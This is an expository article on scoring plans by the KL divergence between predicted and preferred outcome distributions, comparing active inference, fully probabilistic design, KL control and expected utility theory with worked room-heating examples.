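# Scoring plans by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and preferred observations

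## The parts of the objective: a forecast, a target and the divergence between them

In the standard theory of planning under uncertainty, the planner assigns a number to every possible result and favours the plan with the highest average. In another family of methods, the planner specifies how probable each result should be, works out how probable a plan would make it, and scores the plan by the difference between the two distributions. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler defined in 1951.

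Several fields use this idea under different names. Researchers in active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience, call the divergence "risk" and add a second term to it. Control engineers use close relatives of the same score, known as KL control and fully probabilistic design. The preferred distribution is called "prior preferences" in active inference and the "ideal" distribution in fully probabilistic design. The term "target distribution", written C, covers both.

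### The planner and its forecast

The planner may be a person, an animal or a program. At each time step it receives an observation and takes an action, but it never sees the state of the world directly. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heat source, where the feeling of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state that causes it.

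A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which much of the active inference literature calls a "policy". In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) use "policy" only for a rule that makes each action depend on the current state, as in reinforcement learning.

To compare plans, the planner needs a model with two ingredients. One gives the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and the action. The other is the likelihood mapping, A, which gives the probabilities of each observation in each hidden state. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, lay out how a forecast comes out of such a model. The planner first uses Bayes' rule to turn its past observations into beliefs about the present state. It carries those beliefs forward through the plan,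 one action at a time, until it has probabilities for a future state s. Then it applies the likelihood mapping to get probabilities for the future observation o:

Q(o) = Σ A(o|s) Q(s), summing over the states s.

The result is the forecast distribution, Q. It gives each outcome in a finite list a non-negative probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Each plan has its own Q, while the target C is usually the same for all plans.

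The words "forecast" and "target" come from Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. They complain that active inference papers often write P(o) both for the observations the model predicts and for the ones the agent prefers, which can lead to mistakes when someone applies Bayes' rule to it. Van Oostrum and colleagues also avoid this by keeping the preference distribution separate from the model. In their worked example, a maze with a reward in one of two arms, the target gives weight 3 to a reward, 2 to no reward and 1 to a loss, which become probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when divided by their total.

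A smaller example is a planner that controls the heating of one room. An hour from now, a sensor in that room will read either "warm" or "cold". The target gives 0.9 to "warm" and 0.1 to "cold". One available plan is to run the heater on low, and under that plan the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.75 and "cold" 0.25. For now, the sensor is perfect, so its reading always matches the state of the room. A real system of this kind, *EcoNet* (2025), applies active inference to household energy resources and gives its plans a score of the same form.

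### Entropy and the KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

H(Q) = −Σ Q(o) ln Q(o).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With two outcomes, it is largest when they are equally likely, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. The forecast for the low-heat plan has an entropy of 0.562 and the target has 0.325, because the target puts more probability on its likelier outcome. These values use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Base-2 logarithms would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

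The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(Q||C) = Σ Q(o) ln( Q(o) / C(o) ).

For each outcome one takes the ratio of its forecast probability to its target probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the logarithms using the forecast probabilities as weights. For the low-heat plan the sum has two terms:

| Reading | Forecast Q | Target C | ln(Q/C) | Q × ln(Q/C) |
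|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.182 | −0.137 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.916 | 0.229 |
| total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.092 |

The plan scores 0.092 nats, and lower is better. "Warm" contributes a negative amount because it is less probable under the forecast than under the target, but "cold" contributes a larger positive amount. Since e to the power 0.092 is about 1.10, a reading drawn from the forecast is, on a geometric average, 1.10 times as probable under the forecast as under the target.

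The sum is never negative, although single terms can be. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, the average of ln(C/Q) under Q is at most the average of C/Q − 1, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Flipping the sign gives KL(Q||C) ≥ 0. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A plan therefore gets a perfect score only when its forecast matches the target exactly, including the one-in-ten chance of "cold".

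The divergence is not a true distance, although people call it one. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* notes that it is not symmetric and fails the triangle inequality. Swapping the roles in the heating example gives KL(C||Q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), which is 0.072 rather than 0.092. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. In KL(Q||C), the weights are the probabilities the planner predicts under its own plan. If the readings in two rooms are independent under both forecast and target, the divergence for the pair is the sum of the divergences for each room.

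The asymmetry is greatest when a probability is zero. If the forecast gives an outcome zero probability, that outcome adds nothing to the sum, because 0 × ln 0 is taken to be 0. If the target gives an outcome zero probability and the forecast does not, the divergence is infinite under the definition in *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025). Suppose the household had set the target for "cold" at zero. Every plan with any chance of a cold reading, even one in a million, would then score infinity, and the planner could not tell good plans from bad ones unless some plan ruled out "cold" entirely. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by using only distributions that give every outcome a probability above zero.

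### What "risk" means here

In active inference, the risk of a plan is KL(Q||C). *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains the name as the risk of following trajectories that diverge from prior preferences.

Unlike the two usual technical senses of "risk", this one depends on a target distribution. The variance of an outcome measures spread regardless of what anybody prefers. If "warm" counts as 1 and "cold" as 0, the variance is 0.1875 whether the odds are three to one for "warm" or three to one for "cold". A financial risk measure summarises the possible losses on an investment, often to settle how much capital a firm should hold against them. Expected shortfall, for instance, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

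Even within active inference, "risk" has more than one meaning. The forecast and target can describe observations, as in the heating example, or hidden states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) defines risk over states, as do Nuijten and colleagues. The two versions differ whenever the observation does not fully reveal the state.

### Expected free energy

The earlier example assumed a perfect sensor for simplicity. If the sensor instead reads "warm" 90% of the time in a warm room and 15% of the time in a cold one, and a plan makes the room warm with probability 0.8, the probability of a "warm" reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. The forecast over readings is the same as before, and so is the risk, but a reading now leaves some doubt about whether the room is warm.

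Active inference puts a price on that doubt. The full score, called expected free energy and written G, is

G = KL(Q||C) + the average under Q(s) of H(A(·|s)).

The first term is the risk. The second is the ambiguity, which is the average entropy of the observations in each hidden state, weighted by that state's probability under the plan. The readings have an entropy of 0.325 nats in a warm room and 0.423 in a cold room, so the ambiguity is 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.423 = 0.345. Adding the risk of 0.092 gives an expected free energy of G = 0.437. With the perfect sensor, the ambiguity would be zero and G would equal the risk.

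The same number comes out of a calculation that looks quite different. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, defines expected free energy in a form that amounts to the average, under the joint forecast of states and observations, of

ln Q(s) − ln Q(s|o) − ln C(o),

where Q(s|o) is the planner's belief about the state once it has seen o. Bayes' rule says that Q(s)/Q(s|o) equals Q(o)/A(o|s). Putting the second ratio in place of the first turns the expression into ln Q(o) − ln C(o) − ln A(o|s). The first two pieces average to the risk and the last to the ambiguity.

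The expression can also be read in its original form. The average of ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s) is the information gain, the expected change in the planner's beliefs about the hidden state after an observation. In the heating example, the planner starts out 80% sure that the room will be warm. A "warm" reading would raise that to 96% and a "cold" one would lower it to 32%. Each change is measured by the KL divergence from the old belief to the new, and the average is 0.218 nats. The average of ln C(o) under the forecast is the expected log target, here −0.655. Expected free energy is the negative of the sum of these two averages, which gives −0.218 + 0.655 = 0.437, as before. The agreement is exact when the planner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) write the corresponding step with an "approximately equal" sign, because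 practical systems only estimate the updated belief.

Ambiguity affects the choice of plan only if some states give noisier readings than others. Corva shows this with a model in which a single number describes the state and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Two actions leave the planner equally unsure where the state will be, but one keeps the expected position at 0 and the other moves it to 2. If the sensor noise has variance 1 everywhere, both actions have the same ambiguity and yield an information gain of 0.55 nats, so the choice depends only on risk. If the noise variance is instead one plus the square of the position, it is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2, and the information gains are 0.55 and 0.17 nats. Da Costa and colleagues give the everyday example of switching on a light in the dark.

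Some authors include further terms. Nuijten and colleagues use a version that subtracts a novelty term, which favours plans that would help the planner learn the unknown parameters of its own model. This term is zero when the model is known.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory, the older theory used for comparison here, gives each outcome o a utility u(o), and the expected utility of a plan is Σ Q(o) u(o). With a utility of 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold", the low-heat plan has an expected utility of 0.75. Each extra percentage point of probability on "warm" adds 0.01, however probable "warm" already is, so expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

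Why average, though, and not look at the worst case, say? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in detail. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield each outcome with a stated probability. (Economists call this "choice under risk", which is yet another use of the word.) A plan together with its forecast is a lottery in this sense. The theorem imposes four conditions:

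- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if M is at least as good as L, then a chance p of M, with K otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of L with K otherwise, whatever K and p are.

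Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u has an expected value that ranks the lotteries in the same order. That function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Independence is the condition that matters most for the KL divergence. Suppose a household likes plan M at least as well as plan L, then learns that the boiler has a 50% chance of failing, which would leave the room cold under either plan. Under the independence axiom, the household should still like M at least as well as L, because the possible failure is common to both plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement compelling in the abstract, but also describes well-known cases where people violate it without seeming irrational.

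KL(Q||C) does not have the form of an expected utility, because the quantity it averages, ln(Q/C), contains Q itself. The value assigned to "cold", for example, changes with how probable the plan makes "cold". Minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the sum of the expected log target, which is an expected utility with u = ln C, and the entropy of the forecast, which is not linear in the probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore does not directly justify minimising the divergence, and writing a goal this way needs another justification.

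## Deciding whether to write the goal as a divergence

Three groups of researchers arrived at this kind of score and defend it on different grounds. Control engineers in Prague wanted a design method that took less computing. Other control theorists penalized pushing a system away from its default behaviour, and found that this made their equations linear. Researchers in active inference wanted to use one kind of quantity for both perceiving and acting. The Prague engineers also offered axioms, so their defence is the closest to von Neumann and Morgenstern's justification of expected utility.

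### Fully probabilistic design

Engineers usually design a controller by choosing a loss function, which assigns a number to each bad result, and looking for the controller with the lowest average loss. In *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, Kárný (1996) objected that this method takes so much computing that it has very limited use. The original motive for writing the goal as a divergence was to find a more tractable formulation.

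His method covers the whole closed loop, which means the planner and its environment acting on each other. A behaviour b is a complete record of states and actions up to some horizon, and its probability is a product over the time steps:

Q(b) = Π m(s_t | a_t, s_{t−1}) × r(a_t | s_{t−1}).

m is the model of the environment, and r is the decision rule, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The forecast therefore includes the planner's own actions, and the planner may randomise. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, repeat a remark that no outside description of a system is more general than this.

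The designer then writes an ideal distribution of the same shape, with an ideal model m_I and an ideal rule r_I. Kárný and Molnárová (2025), in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*, describe it as high on desired behaviours, low on undesired ones and zero on forbidden ones. Goals and constraints thus go into a single object. The best decision rule is the one that minimises the KL divergence from the closed loop to the ideal, and for a single step it has an explicit formula:

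r*(a) is proportional to r_I(a) × exp(−d(a)),

where d(a) is the KL divergence from the model's prediction under action a to the ideal prediction. Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, gave the general algorithm for longer horizons, which works backwards from the last step.

The formula can lead to odd choices. Suppose the household can run the heater on low, which makes a "warm" reading 75% likely, or leave it off, which makes it 30% likely. The ideal for the readings is still 0.9 and 0.1, and the ideal rule gives each action a probability of one half. Then d is 0.092 for "low" and 1.033 for "off", and the best rule runs the heater with probability 0.72. It leaves the heater off the other 28% of the time because always choosing the same action would depart from the half-and-half rule and add a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

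A designer with no preference among actions can avoid this with Kárný and Molnárová's "leave-to-the-fate" option, which sets the ideal rule equal to whatever rule the planner ends up using. The two rules then cancel inside the logarithm, only d remains, and the best rule is to run the heater. This version brings back the risk term from the room-heating example. Kárný and Molnárová prove that this version is also an ordinary expected-loss problem, in which the loss for a state and an action is ln(m/m_I).

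Kárný and Guy (2010), in *Sharing of Knowledge and Preferences among Imperfect Bayesian Participants*, give roughly this argument for replacing a loss function with a distribution. Any loss function has a best strategy, and that strategy produces some distribution over behaviours. The designer can specify that distribution instead of the loss function. A strategy that reproduces it exactly is optimal, and one that comes close can count as optimal. But finding this distribution requires solving the original problem. In practice designers write the ideal by hand, and there may be no strategy that reaches it. The argument also leaves open how to measure closeness.

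*Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control* (Guillen Pegueroles and Russo, 2019) gives an example of such an unreachable ideal. At each step, the state of the system is 1.27 times its last value, plus 0.04 times the control input, plus noise with variance 0.6. Without control, the state moves further and further from zero. The ideal is a state with mean 0 and variance 0.2, and a control input with mean 0 and variance 0.4. The controller stabilised the system in 100,000 simulated runs, but no controller could match the ideal, because the noise alone contributes three times the state variance it allows. The paper's equations give a long-run state variance of about 1.55.

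The ideal variances in this example work better as weights than as descriptions of a wanted result. Guillen Pegueroles and Russo show that, when the ideal means are zero, the recursive equations are those of the linear quadratic regulator, the standard method for minimising a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control inputs. The weights are the inverses of the ideal variances, here 5 and 2.5, so a squared error is weighted twice as heavily as a squared input of the same size. Unlike the regulator, the fully probabilistic controller adds random variation to its input, which makes the state slightly more variable.

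The "constraint" on the input is therefore only a penalty. A Gaussian is never zero, so a large enough error in the state will justify a very large input. Garrabé and Russo's general formulation keeps constraints separate from the objective, for example by requiring that the state stay inside a given set with at least a stated probability. A designer who needs a guarantee should either write it as a separate constraint or give the forbidden behaviours zero probability in the ideal, though some problems will then have no plan with a finite score.

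A goal written as a probability distribution can also be used to measure how relevant old records are to a new task. In *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies*, Zugarová and Guy (2020) take records from an earlier task on the same system, possibly with different aims. They weight each recorded step by its probability under the new ideal, so they need no separate measure of relevance, and then estimate a decision rule from the weighted records. In their simulations, this rule did better than the optimal rule of fully probabilistic design whenever the model of the system was wrong.

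### How much the axioms assume

Sixteen years after the first proposal, Kárný and Kroupa (2012), in *Axiomatisation of fully probabilistic design*, still called the motivation for the method "mostly heuristic", and set out to give it a foundation. Kárný (2020), in *Axiomatisation of Fully Probabilistic Design Revisited*, later refined their axioms. As Kárný and Molnárová summarise the result, the axioms pick the KL divergence out of a large family, the f-divergences, by a condition about unrelated tasks. An f-divergence has the form

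D(Q, C) = Σ C(b) f(Q(b)/C(b)),

where f is a convex function that equals zero at 1. The condition is that, when someone treats two completely independent tasks as one big task, the best decisions in one must not depend on the other. Despite the similar name, this has little to do with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns chance mixtures of options within one task.

This is a reasonable requirement, but some divergences fail it, including total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Suppose two rooms each have the 0.9 and 0.1 target. In the study, plan A makes "warm" 80% likely and plan B makes it 99% likely. If the forecast for the bedroom matches its target, the total variation for the two rooms together is 0.10 under A and 0.09 under B, so the planner prefers B. If the bedroom is certain to be warm, the totals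 are 0.11 and 0.18, so the planner prefers A. The planner would therefore have to check the bedroom before choosing how to heat the study. With the KL divergence, the bedroom adds the same amount to both plans, so the planner prefers A in both cases.

But the condition does not single out KL if it concerns only the decisions, because the chi-squared divergence, Σ Q²/C − 1, also meets it. For two independent tasks, one plus the divergence of the pair is the product of one plus each divergence, so whatever is best in the study stays best regardless of the bedroom. To exclude chi-squared, one has to require that the scores themselves add up. Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, treat this additivity as a classical requirement of the method.

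Additivity alone does not single out KL(Q||C), because KL(C||Q) is also an f-divergence that adds up over independent tasks. To settle the direction, suppose also that the score is the average, under the forecast Q, of a loss g that depends only on the ratio Q/C, and that the loss for each pair of results is the sum of their separate losses. Ratios multiply for independent tasks, so g(xy) must equal g(x) + g(y) for all positive x and y. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm, so the score must be a multiple of KL(Q||C).

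This is a reasonable argument for choosing KL once someone has decided to compare a forecast with an ideal, but it gives no reason to make that comparison. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive their utility function from preferences, whereas fully probabilistic design starts from a given ideal. Kárný and Molnárová also concede that the axioms allow any divergence when independent tasks cannot be combined into one problem.

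### KL control and the tilted target

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, credit KL control to papers by Emanuel Todorov in 2008 and by Bert Kappen and colleagues in 2009. Here the planner has a reward r(x) for each outcome x, together with a default distribution p0 that describes what would happen without any effort. Departing from the default costs λ times the KL divergence, so the planner maximises

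E_q[r] − λ KL(q||p0),

where q is the forecast under a plan and E_q is the average under it. This looks like ordinary reward with an effort charge, but it is also a divergence from a single target. Define

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) exp(r(x)/λ).

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives ln p* = ln p0 + r/λ − ln Z, and so

KL(q||p*) = KL(q||p0) − E_q[r]/λ + ln Z.

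Multiplying by λ and rearranging,

E_q[r] − λ KL(q||p0) = λ ln Z − λ KL(q||p*).

Since λ ln Z is the same for every plan, maximising the left side is the same as minimising KL(q||p*). The target p* is the default distribution "tilted" towards reward. The tilt weakens as λ grows, bringing p* closer to the default.

For example, suppose an unheated room reads "warm" 40% of the time, "warm" has a reward of 1 and "cold" 0, and λ is 0.5. The tilted target then gives "warm" a probability of 0.831. A plan that makes "warm" 75% likely has an average reward of 0.75 and an effort penalty of 0.126, which leaves 0.624. Its divergence from the tilted target is 0.021 nats. On the right side, λ ln Z is 0.634, and subtracting λ times the divergence also gives 0.624. The 83.1% target is a compromise between a wish for warmth and a dislike of effort, not a preference that anyone in the household stated.

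The identity fails if the default differs between actions, because Z then changes from plan to plan. Zugarová and Guy state that any standard reward problem is a special case of fully probabilistic design, with the reward set to minus the log ratio of the actual to the ideal distribution. Kárný and Molnárová show why the other direction, from a given loss to an ideal, is harder. If the designer multiplies the environment model by exp(−loss) and normalises separately for each sequence of actions, the resulting score is the expected loss plus the expected logarithm of the normalising factor. That extra term can change which actions are best.

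Over several steps, the effort charge has a mathematical advantage. Let ℓ(s) be the cost of being in state s, and suppose that the controller can choose any distribution q for the next state at a price of KL(q||p0). If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, then

v(s) = ℓ(s) + min over q of [ KL(q||p0) + Σ q(s′) v(s′) ].

This minimum is the earlier problem with λ = 1 and with −v as the reward, so it equals −ln Σ p0(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)). Writing z(s) for exp(−v(s)) turns the equation into

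z(s) = exp(−ℓ(s)) Σ p0(s′|s) z(s′).

The unknown quantities z now appear only in a weighted sum, so a computer can find them by solving linear equations, without searching over actions in every state.

The result depends heavily on letting the controller choose any distribution over next states. A heater with three settings, for example, offers only three distributions and their mixtures. Fully probabilistic design assumes, more realistically, that the environment has some randomness the planner cannot change. Its equations are explicit but generally not linear. Kárný describes KL control as an independently proposed special case of fully probabilistic design, which is his method.

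Language model training also uses the tilted target. A developer starts from a model whose probabilities for possible replies serve as p0. Further training rewards good replies, often according to a prediction of human ratings, and penalises the model by λ times its KL divergence from the original. The ideal result is the original distribution multiplied by exp(r/λ) and normalised. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange replies that exploit flaws in the reward.

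### One quantity for perceiving and acting

In active inference, the main argument for writing the goal as a divergence is about organisms rather than computing. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, start from the assumption that people and other large organisms obey classical mechanics. They argue that a sufficiently detailed history of the outside world therefore determines what such an organism observes and does. From this they show that the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative logarithm of its probability, so the organism is more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy.

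This is a claim about how to describe behaviour. The "preferences" in the formula are the probabilities of what the organism will encounter, given its past but not its next actions. In this sense, an organism that reliably drank itself to death would prefer to do so. Da Costa and colleagues also say that one can rewrite any reward-seeking agent that fits their assumptions as an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. That makes the form very general but gives a designer no reason to prefer it.

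The derivation also gives less support to the ambiguity term than to risk. If the outside world fully determines the observations, and the number of possible observations is finite, then ambiguity, the entropy of the observations given the outside world, is zero. Ambiguity matters when the planner uses a coarser, noisy model, as real planners do, but that noise does not follow from the physical assumption. Da Costa and colleagues describe KL control as minimising risk without ambiguity. They also argue separately for the full score on the grounds that it balances exploring against pursuing goals.

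Hafner and colleagues, who include two leading figures in active inference, Karl Friston and Thomas Parr, give an argument that is more useful for building something. They put everything the agent senses into x and the unobserved variables, such as its beliefs about hidden states, into z. There is one joint distribution p(x,z) for what actually happens and one target τ(x,z). The agent minimises KL(p||τ), which splits into

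KL(p(x)||τ(x)) + the average under p(x) of KL(p(z|x)||τ(z|x)).

When the agent perceives, its past inputs are fixed, so it can change only its beliefs. The second term then pushes those beliefs towards the answer that Bayes' rule gives under the target. When the agent acts, it can change its future inputs, and the first term is the risk from the heating example. The work is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

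But a target that serves as both a model and a set of preferences can lead to wishful thinking. With the noisy sensor from the heating example, a "cold" reading should lower the household's belief in a warm room from 0.8 to 0.32. If the household starts from its preferred probability of 0.9 instead, the same reading lowers that belief only to 0.51. The household then thinks the room is slightly more likely to be warm than not, mainly because it wants a warm room.

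Hafner and colleagues avoid this by multiplying an ordinary model of the world by a reward factor exp(r(x)) that depends only on the inputs. The factor cancels when the agent infers its beliefs from a given input, so its preferences no longer affect those beliefs. The target for the inputs is then the model's own distribution multiplied by exp(r(x)), which is the tilted target again with λ = 1. The agent therefore aims partly at what it finds rewarding and partly at what its model already makes probable. Whether the second aim is desirable is a question about the target, not the divergence.

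They also acknowledge that choosing KL is "an additional assumption". Their framework requires only an agent that optimises something and represents its uncertainty with random variables. They note that other divergences would give different solutions when the agent cannot reach the target. When it can, the choice hardly matters, because every sensible divergence is zero at an exact match.

### The direction of the divergence

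Targets are often out of reach, so a designer has to decide what a near miss should cost. The first decision is which distribution supplies the weights. Here are both directions for the heating target of 0.9 "warm" and 0.1 "cold":

| Probability of "warm" under the plan | KL(Q‖C) | KL(C‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.367 |
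| 1 | 0.105 | infinite |

A perfectly reliable heater gets the worst possible score under KL(C||Q), because the target gives "cold" some probability and the plan gives it none. KL(Q||C) penalizes the heater less, at 0.105, but still ranks it slightly below the plan that leaves the room cold a quarter of the time.

The difference matters more when there are several good outcomes. Suppose a household has one heater and likes a warm study and a warm bedroom equally. The target gives each of these a probability of 0.49 and gives 0.02 to both rooms staying cold. One plan heats the study and works 98% of the time. Another uses a faulty switch that heats each room with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.4. Under KL(Q||C), the reliable plan wins, scoring 0.68 against 0.90 for the faulty switch. Under KL(C||Q), the faulty switch wins with 0.42, because the reliable plan never heats the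 bedroom and therefore scores infinity.

KL(C||Q) is a bad choice here for someone who needs one good result. It suits tasks where the main failure is leaving something out, such as fitting a model to data that contain several distinct groups. Da Costa and colleagues describe the behaviour of KL(Q||C) as "mode matching" and say it leads to decisions that avoid disfavoured outcomes. Much of the literature calls KL(Q||C) the "reverse" divergence, although it is the usual one for planning.

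This direction also has a practical advantage. Hafner and colleagues point out that the averages in their score are all taken over the actual distribution, so an agent can estimate them from samples of what the system does. To estimate KL(C||Q), the agent would have to sample from the target and work out how probable each sample is under the plan, which is difficult if the target includes things the agent has never brought about.

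### Replacing KL with another divergence

Kungurtsev and Russo keep the rest of fully probabilistic design and replace KL with the Tsallis divergence, which comes from statistical physics. It has an adjustable number r, the entropic index, and is the average under the forecast of

((Q/C)^(r−1) − 1) / (r − 1).

As r approaches 1 this becomes ln(Q/C), so KL is a special case. At r = 2 it is the chi-squared divergence.

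The index controls how much large ratios raise the score. Suppose the target allows a one-in-a-million chance of a burst pipe and a plan makes the chance one in a thousand. The divergence is 0.0009 at r = 0.5, 0.0059 for KL and 0.998 at r = 2. A planner using r = 2 will strongly avoid plans that risk a burst pipe, while one using r = 0.5 will give that risk very little weight. For r below 1, the score can never exceed 1/(1 − r), even when the target gives an outcome zero probability. This prevents infinite scores, but it also means that the target can't completely rule out any outcome.

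Kungurtsev and Russo recommend values of r above 1 for systems with extreme events, such as financial markets and the climate, because they say this makes the divergence less sensitive to rare events. The burst pipe example shows the opposite effect. Under their definition, a larger r makes the score more sensitive to a rare event that is more likely under the plan than under the target, and these are usually the events a planner worries about. Anyone choosing r should work out a few such cases first.

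The main drawback of the change is that it complicates the computation. For two independent parts with Tsallis divergences D₁ and D₂, the definition gives a total of D₁ + D₂ + (r − 1)D₁D₂. (Kungurtsev and Russo print 1 − r instead of r − 1, which does not fit their definition.) Because of the product term, a single backward pass through the steps is no longer enough. Kungurtsev and Russo instead start with a guess for all the decision rules, do a complete backward pass with some quantities held at the guessed values, and use the result as the next guess. They prove that repeating this converges to the best solution. The alternative is workable, but it gives up much of the simplicity that led Kárný to the method in 1996.

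### When a plain utility function serves as well

A designer can often get the same decisions from a utility function, without specifying a full distribution. This is clearest when every plan leaves the outcome equally uncertain. The entropy of the forecast is then the same for all plans, so minimising KL(Q||C) ranks them the same way as maximising the average of ln C. Hafner and colleagues note this for environments that are deterministic or have the same amount of noise everywhere. For example, if a thermostat setting changes the expected temperature but not how much the temperature fluctuates, a utility of ln C is enough.

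The linear quadratic regulator is similar. An engineer who wants a small error and a small control input can choose two weights directly. Describing them as the variances of an ideal Gaussian adds a random input that the engineer probably did not want.

Someone whose goal is a loss function can still use a divergence as a computing method. Kárný and Molnárová give a safe way to do this, which is to multiply a single reference distribution over complete behaviours by exp(−loss/λ) and normalise once. The rule that minimises the divergence from this ideal has an expected loss above the lowest possible one by at most λ times the divergence between the best rule's behaviour and the reference. If that divergence is 4.6 nats and λ is 0.01, the excess is at most 0.046. As λ shrinks to zero, so does the excess, and the method becomes equivalent to minimising ordinary expected loss.

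Kárný and Molnárová describe fully probabilistic design as a strict extension of expected-loss problems because its best rules are random, while an expected-loss problem with a single best action in each state has a deterministic solution. The extra generality is worth having only if someone wants random behavior, such as the heater staying off 28% of the time.

A few goals are about proportions. A doctor running a clinical trial may need each patient to have an even chance of receiving the drug or the placebo. Assigning utilities to "drug" and "placebo" cannot make the even split the only best choice. If the two utilities differ, the best plan is always to give the one with the higher utility, and if they are equal, every split is equally good, including giving everyone the drug. KL(Q||C) with a target of one half for each is lowest only at the even split.

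## Choosing what the target describes: wants or expectations, observations or states

The heating target gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 because the household likes warmth, and it would still do so if the room had been cold all winter. Much of the active inference literature, however, describes the target as what the planner expects. Treating the target as a want or as an expectation leads to different probabilities and different rules for revising them. If the sensor is imperfect, the designer also has to choose whether the target describes observations or hidden states.

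### Preferences as prior beliefs

The proposal that preferences are expectations comes from the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston about how organisms stay alive. A human body is almost always close to 37 °C, so a model m of its life assigns high probability to temperatures near 37 °C and very low probability to 30 °C. The "surprise" of an observation o is −ln P(o|m). A body that keeps its average surprise low stays near the temperatures it needs, and the theory can describe this without using the concepts of reward or desire.

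Friston and colleagues brought the idea into planning in 2015. They define preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior" (quoted in Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024, *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*). Parr, Pezzulo and Friston take the same view in their 2022 textbook, but admit that it looks strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning, where value and belief are separate.

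The philosopher Andy Clark gives an example of how an expectation could cause an action. A person who wants a glass of water predicts that they are already drinking one. This prediction conflicts with what they sense, and they can remove the conflict either by drinking or by giving up the prediction. The outcome depends on "precision", the weight the brain gives to a prediction relative to the evidence. If the prediction has enough weight, the person keeps it and acts to make it true. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, concludes that desires are webs of prior beliefs. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

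### The dark room

If organisms only want to avoid surprise, they should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it is hard to predict. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this objection, the "dark-room problem", in a 2012 paper written as a conversation. Friston answers that the objection confuses the entropy of the observations with their average surprise. A dark room does make the entropy low, since entropy depends only on the observations, but average surprise also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities.

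Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and everything else 0.95. If the animal stays in a dark room, its observations have zero entropy, but each one has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. If it goes out and observes darkness 5% of the time, the entropy rises to 0.20 nats and the average surprise falls to 0.20 nats. On Friston's account, animals that live in caves have models that make darkness probable.

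This answers the objection as stated. With the animal's model as the target, the KL divergence is 3.00 for staying and zero for leaving, so it also favours leaving. But this result depends entirely on the 0.05, and some choice of model would make almost any behaviour look like surprise avoidance. Thornton makes this complaint in the same conversation. If the theorist can pick any model, the hypothesis is true by definition, and if the theorist can't, it favours the dark room. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, where an organism is here because it is fit and fit because it is here. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, objects that existing and being well adapted are different things, since a change in the environment can make a living organism sterile. He allows that the free energy principle might avoid the dark-room problem, but only as a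 highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

Someone building a planner can ignore the circularity, because they don't have to explain why a household likes warmth to use the KL divergence. But someone using it to explain an animal's behaviour needs evidence about the target that doesn't come from the behaviour itself.

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived the objection with Klein's argument about hunger. Hunger in an empty room is easy to predict. In Klein's words, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A system that only minimises prediction error therefore needs some further reason to leave the room when it gets hungry.

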